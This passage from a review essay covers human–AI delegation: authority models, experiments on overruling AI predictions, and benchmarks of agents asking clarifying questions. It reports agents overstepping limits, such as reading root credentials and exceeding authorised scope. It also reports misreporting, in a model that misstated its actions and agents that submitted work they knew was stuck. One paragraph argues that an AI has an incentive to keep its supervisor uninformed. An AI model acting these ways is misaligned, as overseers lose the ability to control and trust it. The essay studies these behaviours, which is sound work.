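These comparisons take each side's knowledge as given, but people put more effort into understanding a decision when it is theirs to make. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows too little to choose for herself approves whatever her subordinate suggests, so the subordinate has the real authority. The executive who can't read code is in the same position whenever she approves a rewrite on the agent's word.

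In their model, both the boss and the subordinate can spend effort on learning which project is best. The more the boss investigates, the more often she overrules the subordinate, and the less reason he has to investigate himself. Giving him formal authority encourages his initiative, but she loses control over the choice. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which he can start without approval and she can stop him later. Stopping him hurts her too, so she steps in only when the loss from letting him continue is large. This resembles the way experienced users supervise Claude Code.

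A subordinate may also hold back information that would help the boss investigate. He finds out for himself which project he prefers with probability e, and her preferred project gives him a share β of his best possible benefit. He gains from her being better informed only if β exceeds e. If he finds out 90% of the time, he should help her only if her choice gives him more than 90% of what his own would. An AI that nearly always understands its own code would therefore have a reason to keep its supervisor uninformed even if their goals differed only a little. If the subordinate has formal authority, this reason disappears, because she can no longer overrule him.

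*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies the model to an organisation that can give the final decision to an employee or an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E, at no extra cost. The employee must put in effort to find any option, and her preferences differ slightly from the organisation's.

If the AI decides, her work matters only when the AI has found nothing, so her benefit from being informed is proportional to 1 − E. If she decides, that benefit is proportional to 1 − βE, because being informed lets her choose her own favourite instead of accepting the AI's. She therefore works at least as hard when she decides. Athey and colleagues warn that she may "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI decides.

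For a simple case, suppose the burden of her effort rises with the square of that effort, and these two expressions give the probability that she is informed. Suppose also that the AI's choice gives her half of her best possible benefit, and that her choice gives the organisation 80% of its best possible benefit.

| How often the AI finds the best option | She is informed, if she decides | She is informed, if the AI decides | Organisation's payoff, if she decides | Organisation's payoff, if the AI decides |
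|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 100% | 100% | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| **30%** | 85% | 70% | 0.725 | 0.692 |
| **60%** | 70% | 40% | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| **90%** | 55% | 10% | 0.845 | 0.908 |

The AI should take over the decision once it finds the best option more than about two thirds of the time. (The paper's formula for this case inverts the ratio of the two efforts, which makes it seem that the AI should always decide.) But with these numbers, the organisation is better off with no AI at all unless the AI that decides succeeds more than 75% of the time, because a weaker one discourages more work than it replaces.

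For this reason, Athey and colleagues find that an organisation might deliberately choose a less reliable AI, or one whose suggestions the employee dislikes so much that she works to avoid them. Few companies would buy such a system on purpose, and the effect depends on how strongly effort responds to incentives. Their model assumes that the human is the side with divergent goals and that both sides' reports are verifiable, so it covers neglect rather than deception.

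It does suggest a cost that Tong's threshold leaves out, because the threshold is calculated as if the supervisor's ability to make a good correction were fixed. If an agent seldom asks, she has less reason to keep up with its work and may know too little to answer when a serious question comes up.

### A human who gains when the AI is wrong

The human may also have her own interest in how the AI performs. In *Working with AI*, Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024) study a decision-maker who receives an AI's honest opinion, combines it with her own evidence, and makes the final choice. Once she has chosen, she prefers the AI to have been wrong, because she then gets credit for doing better than the machine if she was right and can share the blame if she was wrong.

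The payoff is 1 if both are right and −1 if both are wrong. Being right alone is worth R, which is at least 1, and being wrong alone is worth W, which is at most −1. Their ratio

$$\gamma=\frac{R+1}{1-W}$$

measures how attractive it is to disagree with the AI.

Suppose a reviewer checks payments for fraud, and 60% of the payments are legitimate. One of three strategies is best for her.

- In the *AI-led* strategy, she copies the AI.
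- In the *DM-led* strategy (for "decision-maker"), she relies on her own evidence and ignores the AI.
- In the *Guided* strategy, she reports fraud only if both her own evidence and the AI point to it.

Let r be the AI's odds of being right divided by hers, and k the prior odds that a payment is legitimate, here 1.5. The Guided strategy is best when

$$\frac{r}{k}\le\gamma\le rk.$$

She should copy the AI below this range and ignore it above this range, unless γ is so large that she would contradict the AI even when her own evidence agreed with it.

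Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and being right alone is worth 3 while being wrong alone is worth −1, so γ = 2. A reviewer who is right 74% of the time on her own uses the Guided strategy, and about 81% of her decisions are correct. A reviewer who is right 76% of the time on her own relies on herself, because she has more to gain from beating the AI than from listening to it, and only 76% of her decisions are correct.

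Fear of blame has the opposite effect. If being right alone brings no extra credit but being wrong alone is worth −3, γ is 0.5. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time then starts to copy the AI once the AI's accuracy passes 75%, so a slight improvement in the AI lowers the share of correct decisions from 81% to 75%.

If R is 3 and W is −3, the two effects cancel, and the reviewer's best strategy is also the most accurate of the three. An organisation can therefore fix the problem by adjusting credit and blame, without changing the AI or the reviewer.

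These incentives also affect what an AI should learn from a correction. The AI should give full weight to corrections from a reviewer who ignores it, because they rest on separate evidence. A reviewer who copies the AI will never correct it, so it can learn nothing from her approval.

Lagziel and Tsodikovich support these payoffs with a 2024 study of tennis umpires by Almog and colleagues, which estimates that umpires suffer a significant psychological penalty when an AI overrules them. This supports a penalty for being wrong when the machine is right, but it is weaker evidence that people enjoy the machine's mistakes. The timing also differs, since umpires make their call before the machine corrects it, whereas the reviewer hears from the AI first.

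### Whether a trained AI has a fixed, known bias

Sobel and Crawford's calculation and Dessein's ranking assume that both sides know the direction and size of the bias. Aghion and Tirole, and Athey and colleagues, assume only that both sides know how closely their interests agree on average. In Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model, the human is the one with the bias. She can know what it is, but an AI would have to guess it in order to allow for it.

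For a trained AI, the assumption that its bias is fixed is easier to defend than the assumption that its bias is known. A model whose parameters no longer change may have stable tendencies, and its developer could measure some of them over many cases. But Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that such a system acts as if it had preferences from its training, which may differ from the user's and which she can't directly control. In their model, the AI's payoff depends on the conversation and not on what happens afterwards, so an AI adviser may maximise how helpful its advice seems at the time. It may then overemphasise a product's most surprising features, good or bad. In one of their examples, a rational user gains nothing from an AI even though all the information it gives her is accurate. The direction of such a slant changes from one question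 to the next, so no single correction will remove it.

The user may misreport as well. In another of their examples, she tells the AI what she wants, and it searches for the option that best fits her stated preferences, minus a penalty its designer set for undesirable results. A user who knows the penalty and the options can exaggerate her preferences to offset it. If she doesn't know what options exist, exaggerating can lead to a bad result.

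Uncertainty about the bias can reverse the choice between acting and asking. In a variant of the testing example, the agent has no bias with probability 0.9 and a bias of 1, or ten days, with probability 0.1, and only the agent knows which. Letting it decide now loses 0.1 × 1² = 0.1 on average, which is worse than ignoring it. The executive does much better if she asks the agent for a figure, believes any answer up to about 7.6 days and treats every higher claim as 7.6. An unbiased agent then tells the truth up to that point, a biased one always claims the maximum, and her average loss is only about 0.019. She would do equally well to let the agent decide with a cap of 7.6 days. Full delegation is dangerous here because the loss grows with the square of the bias, so a small chance of a large bias matters more than a small bias that is always present.

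Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested a related case with people in a laboratory. Only the worker knew which of four situations had arisen, and the worker and manager preferred the same project in all but one. The manager could choose a project after hearing from the worker, or let the worker choose from a list that the manager could shorten. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when interests conflicted. Their messages conveyed more than the simplest equilibria predicted, perhaps because a few managers believed what they heard, which gave workers a reason to keep their messages meaningful. When a conflict was more likely, managers who delegated allowed the worker fewer projects, but how often managers delegated showed no significant trend.

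## How people decide when to overrule an AI

In Tong's model, the human either draws the right conclusion from the AI's behaviour or follows the myopic rule and draws none. Most people probably do something in between. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) reports a 2024 experiment that measured how people use an AI's predictions when they check facts online.

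### What people do with a prediction

In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% of the statements in the database were true. For each statement, participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, could search the web, and then gave their own probability. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning another $20.

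The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues *calibrated* its predictions, so that 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. Participants read an explanation of this in the instructions and took a short quiz to check that they had understood it.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always copied the AI. There were only two possible answers, so every override either corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one. Because the two accuracy rates were nearly equal, only about half of the overrides improved the answer.

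Overruling helped much more in some cases than in others. Agarwal and colleagues describe the pattern with a function V(x), the probability that a person answers correctly after learning that a statement has probability x of being true. Someone who copied the AI would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x).

| The AI's probability that the statement is true | Copying the AI is right | People who see the prediction are right |
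|---|---|---|
| **24%** | 76% | 73% |
| **57%** | 57% | 64% |
| **81%** | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident, meaning that it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. A perfect reasoner could never do worse than the AI, because she would overrule it only when her own evidence was strong enough. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at least 7.7% of participants' mistakes came from combining the evidence badly.

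### Too much faith in themselves

A person may overrule a confident AI because she underrates the AI or overrates her own judgment. The participants did overrate their own judgment. 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

To separate the two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used data from a second stage, in which people judged some statements with predictions and others without. The judgements made without predictions show how much people knew on their own. One simple model of how they combined this knowledge with the AI's prediction is

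$$\text{odds}(p)=\text{odds}(x)^{\,b}\times\text{odds}(s)^{\,c},$$

where p is the participant's final probability, x is the AI's, and s is what her own evidence suggests. If the prior odds are even and the two sides have separate evidence, both exponents should be 1. For the fact-checkers, b was 0.8 and c was 1.6. An earlier study of professional radiologists found the opposite bias, with b at 0.26 and c at 0.87.

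Suppose the AI's evidence favours a statement by 4 to 1 and a person's own evidence is 3 to 1 against it. The statement has a 57% chance of being true. The fact-checkers' exponents give 34% and the radiologists' give 36%, so both groups would overrule the AI. The fact-checkers would do so because they trust themselves too much, and the radiologists because they trust the AI too little.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. The calculation assumes that everyone combines evidence the same way, and it was not pre-registered. If the calculation is right, telling these people how reliable the AI is would achieve little, and showing them their own record of mistakes might achieve more. The radiologists would need the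 opposite advice. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outsiders, while amateurs overrate themselves but are open to advice. This is a guess, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

The exponent b also gives a rough idea of how a warehouse operator might respond to a robot's question. If she ignored questions completely, b would be 0, which is the myopic rule. When 5% of shelves are unsound, a cautious operator should stop a retrieval if the robot is at least about 10 times as likely to ask about an unsound shelf as about a sound one. An operator who discounted questions as much as the fact-checkers discounted predictions would stop it only if the ratio was at least 17. With the radiologists' discount, the ratio would have to exceed 6,000. People may not treat a question like a numerical prediction, but these figures suggest that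 someone can give the AI's questions a little weight and still act almost as if she had ignored them.

People also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was more confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated certain to be true than on one given a 50% chance. In the second stage, seeing the AI's predictions lowered the average time per statement from about 48 seconds to 45, and the share of statements for which people clicked a search link from 42% to 37%.

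This had little effect on what participants found out for themselves. The accuracy of their own evidence fell by 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI rated below 25%, but by only 0.1 points across all statements. Athey and colleagues' worry that people will stop paying attention therefore seems minor here. But the first stage took the typical participant 44 minutes, and someone who supervises a reliable agent for months has far more time to lose interest.

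### Choosing which cases to automate

Once a designer has estimated V, she can decide who should handle each case without knowing why people respond as they do. She compares V(x) with max(x, 1 − x), lets the AI decide wherever copying it would be more accurate, and leaves the rest to people.

She must also decide whether to show people the prediction. Suppose half of the cases she passes on have a probability of 35% and half have 65%. If she hides the predictions and reveals only the average, people have a 62% chance, V(0.5), of being right. If she shows them, the chance is the average of V(0.35) and V(0.65), which is at least as high whenever the curve is *convex* (bends upwards). The estimated curve is roughly convex, so showing the prediction is best. If people had made much less effort when the AI was confident, the curve could have bent the other way, and hiding some of the predictions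 would have been better.

The best policy is therefore to automate cases where the AI's prediction is below 33% or above 69%, and to give people the rest along with the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decides confident cases, people see its prediction on the rest** | 75.1% | 74.9% |
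| **AI decides confident cases, people see only an average for the rest** | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| **People decide everything and see the prediction** | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| **People decide everything and see one of three signals** | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| **People decide everything without predictions** | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and beat having people make every decision with the AI's predictions in view by 2.6 points. Nearly all the benefit came from assigning each case to the person or the AI, whichever was better at it. Showing people the AI's prediction for each uncertain case added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

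A designer might instead exaggerate the AI's confidence to make people follow it, for example by reporting 75% as 100%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people believed the reports. Once people learned to allow for the exaggeration, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, below the 73.5% predicted for honest reports.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, if people responded to its predictions as they did to GPT-4o's. With web search, Sol is right about 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would pass only 13.9% of cases to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's predictions but made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. People may be able to help even less than these figures suggest, because when the researchers checked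 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

Applying this policy directly to the warehouse would be a mistake. A fact-checker has no private preferences about whether a statement is true, so an AI that is sure of the facts also knows the right answer. A robot that is certain a shelf is unsound still doesn't know whether its operator minds, so it should ask. A designer should therefore automate the cases where the AI is confident about the right *action*. She should also compare expected losses rather than accuracy, since a toppled stack is worse than an unnecessary delay.

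### Counting the same evidence twice

The fact-checkers and GPT-4o mostly made different mistakes. When true and false statements were analyzed separately, the correlation between the probabilities they gave was between 0.13 and 0.20. But an engineer and a coding agent may have read many of the same test reports. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows when an AI's advice harms someone who counts such shared evidence twice.

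Suppose an engineer is estimating how much a rewrite will slow the login service. Her general experience is worth as much as ten test reports, and she has also read ten actual reports. The AI has read three and tells her their average. She has already seen two of those three, but she treats the average as if it came from three new reports.

If we scale her expected squared error to 1 with experience alone, her ten reports reduce it to 0.5, and the AI's advice then raises it to 0.51. The advice adds one new report, but it also makes her count the two shared reports twice, which increases her error by more than the new report reduces it.

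In the general formula, τ₀, τ_H and τ_A measure how much evidence there is in her experience, in what she has read, and in what the AI has read. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. Her expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+2\lambda\,\frac{\tau_A}{T}\right),$$

where T is the total of the three amounts of evidence. Her error would be 1/T if all the evidence were separate, and the bracket shows how much the overlap increases it. If ten reports count as 1, T is 2.3 and λ is 2/3 in the example. Separate evidence would give an error of 0.435, and the overlap raises this by about 17%, to 0.51.

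In the next table, the overlap stays at two thirds, but the AI reads more. The AI has the same general experience as the engineer.

| Reports the AI has read | Engineer alone | Engineer with the AI's advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.769 |
| **6** | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.625 |
| **9** | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.526 |
| **12** | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.455 |

Amin and colleagues prove that advice always helps such a person if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if

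$$\tau_A>(2\lambda-1)(\tau_0+\tau_H).$$

In this case, the AI should withhold its advice until it has read at least seven reports. From about eleven reports onwards, it should decide alone. If the overlap exceeds three quarters, it is never best for the engineer to decide with the AI's advice. She should decide alone until the AI has read more reports than she has, and after that the AI should decide.

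An engineer who allowed for the overlap would never do worse with advice than without it. The AI could also help by passing on only the report she hasn't read, which would lower her error to 0.476. Amin and colleagues similarly recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss.

Their paper reports no new experiment, but it cites several in which people treated related sources as independent. The model also assumes that she otherwise gives the AI's advice full weight. If she gave the average of the three reports only a quarter of that weight, roughly the radiologists' discount, her error would be 0.492, slightly lower than with no advice. Distrusting the AI can therefore reduce the error of someone who would otherwise count the same evidence twice.

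Good advice can also do harm if the human follows only part of it. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give an example with a safe route worth 0.5 and a risky one that requires a second choice, worth +1 if she gets it right and −1 if she doesn't. Left alone, the user takes the safe route. An assistant recommends the risky route and then the right second choice. If she accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise picks the safe route first and guesses at the second choice, she can expect

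$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\alpha^2.$$

At α = 1/4 this is about 0.44, which is worse than no help, and the advice helps only if she accepts more than half of it. Dieckow and Murena tested assistants on simulated users. When users grew less willing to accept suggestions over time, an assistant that could stay silent saved its suggestions for the critical moments.

### When the human knows more about the case

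Judges often know things about a defendant that an algorithm doesn't, whereas the fact-checkers could look things up but had no special knowledge of the statements. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm that advised them. The researchers added details from the case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation, to a model that predicted the judges' decisions. The model's predictions improved for the judges who had outperformed the algorithm and got worse for the others. This suggests that the more successful judges made good use of details the algorithm lacked.

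Such judges may be unusual. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, cite work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) showing that many judges do worse when they override an algorithm. Judges may also add prejudice to the algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* reports a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race, age, employment and marital status predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice.

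An AI that learns from corrections should therefore estimate the two error rates separately for each supervisor, since an average would give too little weight to the good judges and too much to the rest. But overrides are harder to score in court than in a fact-checking experiment, because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if free. Similarly, de Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor never learns what the biopsies she skips would have shown. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), on algorithm-assisted college advising, suggests assigning advisers to students at random and recording how the advisers interpret and act on each recommendation. This would help separate the advisers' contribution from the algorithm's.

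### Whether people treat a referral as evidence

All of these people received a prediction or a recommendation, but Tong's operator receives only a question and has to work out what it implies about the shelf.

The closest experiments concern *selective prediction*, in which an AI defers to a person on cases it is unsure about. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), participants judged real conservation data, and the researchers varied whether participants saw the AI's prediction and whether they knew that it had deferred to them. Participants were significantly more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. So knowing that an AI has deferred can change what people do. But this knowledge may only have made them look harder, which would improve their accuracy even if they inferred nothing about the case.

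An AI can also mislead people when it withholds a prediction and leaves the decision to them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that gave predictions for some conditions and withheld them for others. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from following bad advice, but it made the clinicians miss more conditions. They had all confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction was not evidence either way. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or the conditions the AI did mention may have come to mind more easily. The increase in missed conditions appeared only in clinicians who were new to AI.

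The fact-checking experiment shows how much people could gain from understanding what a referral implies. Suppose the AI accepts every statement it rates as more than 58% likely to be true and refers the rest without a prediction. People who still believed that 65% of statements were true would judge 61.2% of the referred statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues predict that this would rise to 65.3% for people who knew how the referral changed the odds. They didn't test this policy. When they did refer cases without individual predictions, they told participants that 57% of those statements were true, so participants didn't have to work out the percentage from the referral.

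Guo and Spiess study the same inference in theory, using an algorithm that chooses which facts about a case to show. A *sophisticated* reader asks why it chose those facts, while a *naive* one considers only the facts themselves. Guo and Spiess prove that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. A designer who doesn't know which kind of supervisor the agent has should therefore let the agent say what it has found ("some users will be unable to log in") rather than rely on its question alone.

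None of these experiments directly tests whether people treat a question as evidence that a proposal is harmful. A test could give two groups the same proposals and the same questions, without any probabilities. One group would know that the AI asks mainly about harmful proposals, and the other would know that it asks at random. If people reason as Tong's joint optimum requires, the first group should stop far more of the proposals it is asked about.

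## How well language-model agents ask and take correction

Researchers can test whether a language model's questions are evidence that something is wrong by giving it some tasks with complete instructions and others with a gap that only the user can fill, then comparing how often it asks in each case.

### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 software faults whose descriptions human reviewers had judged sufficient. GPT-4o rewrote each description to leave out much of the detail. The researchers then gave an agent either the full or the shortened version and recorded whether it asked any questions in its first three turns. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered only from the full description.

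They tried three prompts. The neutral one told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear. The moderate one told it to make sure it had all the information before going ahead, and the strong one told it that asking was critical to success. Some of the results, for models from 2025 or earlier, were:

| Model | Prompt | Asks when details are missing | Asks when nothing is missing | Ratio |
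|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | Neutral | 56% | 8% | 7 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | Strong | 82% | 3% | 27 |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.5** | Moderate | 91% | 24% | 3.8 |
| **Claude Sonnet 3.5** | Strong | 90% | 36% | 2.5 |
| **DeepSeek-v2** | Neutral | 69% | 30% | 2.3 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | Strong | 94% | 93% | 1.0 |
| **Qwen 3 Coder** | Any | 0% | 0% | – |

The ratio shows how much a user can learn from being asked. If one instruction in ten is incomplete, then when Sonnet 4 asks a question, the chance that something is missing is 75% under the strong prompt and 44% under the neutral prompt. When Llama asks, the chance is still about 10%.

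Prompts that encouraged asking made Sonnet 4 better at both asking when it should and staying quiet when it shouldn't. They had no such effect on most of the other models. Sonnet 3.5 asked more needless questions under the strong prompt than under the moderate one, without catching more gaps. DeepSeek-v2 asked less the more the prompt encouraged it. Qwen 3 Coder asked only when a separate experiment made asking compulsory.

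Suppose Sonnet 4 recognised unsound shelves as well as it recognised missing details. A cautious warehouse operator should then stop the retrievals Sonnet 4 asked about under either prompt when 30% of shelves are unsound, only under the strong prompt when 5% are, and under neither when 1% are. Real gaps are probably harder to spot than the ones in this test, because the shortened descriptions looked very different from the originals and GPT-4o had removed code and error messages more thoroughly than people do when they write a vague report.

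The answers helped the agents. When they were required to ask questions, Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many faults from the shortened descriptions as from the full ones, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama. Sonnet 4 also got about as much information from four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder got from six, because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

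### Gaps that appear during the work

A coding agent often discovers what it doesn't know only after it has started. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) withheld three to five pieces of essential information from each of 300 database and software tasks. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

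| Model (April 2026) | Database gaps it asks about | Database questions that hit a gap | Software gaps it asks about | Software questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

When given all the facts and up to three attempts, these models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to ask for the facts, they completed 5% to 39%. On the software tasks, they completed 67% to 85% when given the facts and less than 10% when they had to ask.

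The share of questions that addressed a gap can't be compared with the ratios in *Ambig-SWE*, because every task here had several gaps. In ordinary work, many tasks have no gaps, so more of the questions would presumably be unnecessary.

Letting an agent ask all its questions at the start wouldn't solve this. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the written task. Unlike Tong's robot, which always acts on what it knows about the shelf, a language model may also recognise a fault and still not ask. In 45% of one class of its failures, Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

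An agent can also ask too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and only then told the user. The benchmark has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, and it scores only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always asks therefore scores zero, and one that ignores the content of the task can't exceed 25%. Of the 17 models tested by July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

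### Not knowing what is allowed

In October 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared different kinds of gap. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3 in four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's tools and context when it works as an agent. Each of 48 tasks came in a complete version and six flawed ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints on the agent's actions were either ambiguous or missing. The averages across all the models and harnesses were:

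| What is unclear | Asks if it is ambiguous | Asks if it is missing | Keeps to the rules if it is ambiguous | Keeps to the rules if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | 13% | 32% | 94% | 93% |
| **Context** | 12% | 16% | 92% | 92% |
| **Constraints** | 6% | 5% | 47% | 5% |

The agents asked least when their instructions left out constraints, which is also when their actions were most likely to be unwelcome. This is understandable, because a missing constraint doesn't stop an agent from working the way a missing goal does. Without the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but every completed run broke a rule the user had in mind. One agent read a file of root credentials while creating a storage folder.

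Even when the instructions mentioned a restriction but left its scope unclear, the agents asked in only 6% of runs and broke the rules in more than half. These failures seem harder to excuse than breaking a rule that nobody mentioned. In these cases, as in the warehouse, only the user knows that the proposal would harm her.

The agents received no replies to their questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues assigned each run that included a question the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because so few of those runs included a question.

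The harness mattered as much as the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of flawed runs in the NullClaw harness and 3% in the OpenClaw harness. A user who has learned to interpret this model's questions in one product could therefore misread them badly in another. When nothing was missing, NullClaw also made the models ask about six percentage points more often than the other harnesses did. Models in NullClaw asked on an average of 26.6% of flawed tasks, so a question there was at most about four times as likely on a flawed task as on a complete one.

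The newest models ask more than most others, but still not often. *PersonaCUABench*, also from October 2026, tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had an asking rate of 23.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all the models, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest were irrelevant.

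Users can change how often agents ask by saying when they want to be consulted. On tasks that involve an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review it first, and in 16% when she told the agent to go ahead. Most of the questions in the first group were only requests for confirmation. Stating a preference helps a user who knows she is cautious, because the agent then knows which type she is, but these results don't show that the agent can pick out the proposals she should worry about.

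The earlier rules for asking all assume that an AI will stop and ask when its rule requires it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release after tests in which the model tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within scope.

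### What users say when asked

Most of these benchmarks use a simulated user who has the missing fact ready, but real users are less helpful. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) studied planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, with 19 people and a simulated user. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's replies before the researchers adjusted the simulation to behave more like people.

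If a warehouse operator's answers to a robot were equally unreliable, only 57% of them would prevent the harm. The robot should then ask about an unsound shelf only if the chance that she was cautious exceeded about 0.21 rather than 0.12. An agent tuned on an ideal user will therefore ask too often, unless it also learns to phrase its questions so that people can answer them.

The same benchmark included some facts that did not affect the best plan but were worded like those that did. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the unimportant ones. Their questions were broadly relevant to the task but only weakly targeted the facts that would change the decision.

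Simulated users can also make the opposite mistake and invent details. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. The average score was 0.14 in cases with a contradictory answer and 0.29 in the others. An agent that follows a contradictory answer will look worse for having asked, even though the simulated user made the mistake.

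### Training agents to ask

Prompting models to ask clarifying questions has had mixed results. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that the models they prompted either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead propose one reward for asking only when the query is ambiguous and another for how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which is close to a direct measure of the question's value.

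Trinh and colleagues used simpler rewards to train Qwen3 32B, an open model. The model gained 0.3 for each question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that didn't. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

Under the first two rewards, a question with probability p of finding a gap is worth asking when 0.3p exceeds 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, the final reward adds another 0.25 for each one found, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. A developer who chose these rewards would in effect be deciding that a user should tolerate five or six needless questions for each useful one. That may suit tasks with several gaps that must all be filled, but it would be a poor rule for a supervisor with a hundred agents.

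After training on 120 tasks in each field, the model found more gaps in tasks it hadn't seen, and a smaller share of its questions were irrelevant. It also completed more of the tasks. Training only on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of typical gaps.

Other trained systems improved too. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Because the second figure averages over vague and clear instructions, the agent must have asked needlessly about at least 16% of the clear ones. It was therefore at most about five times as likely to ask about a vague instruction as a clear one. That ratio is well below Sonnet 4's best, but the two are hard to compare because *CLEAT* used easier, shorter instructions.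 *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model solely to write questions about software tasks. The model did as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, reaching 88% of the performance that a full description allowed.

So training can improve both error rates together, as it did in Overman and Bayati's simulated tasks. Their trained model became about 25 times as likely to ask at a risky step as at a safe one. But the clarification benchmarks reward an agent for finding out what the user has left unsaid. An agent that has found a race condition already knows the important fact and needs to recognise that the user might object. The benchmarks don't test whether it can do that, though better clarification may help.

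### Asking and interrupting in practice

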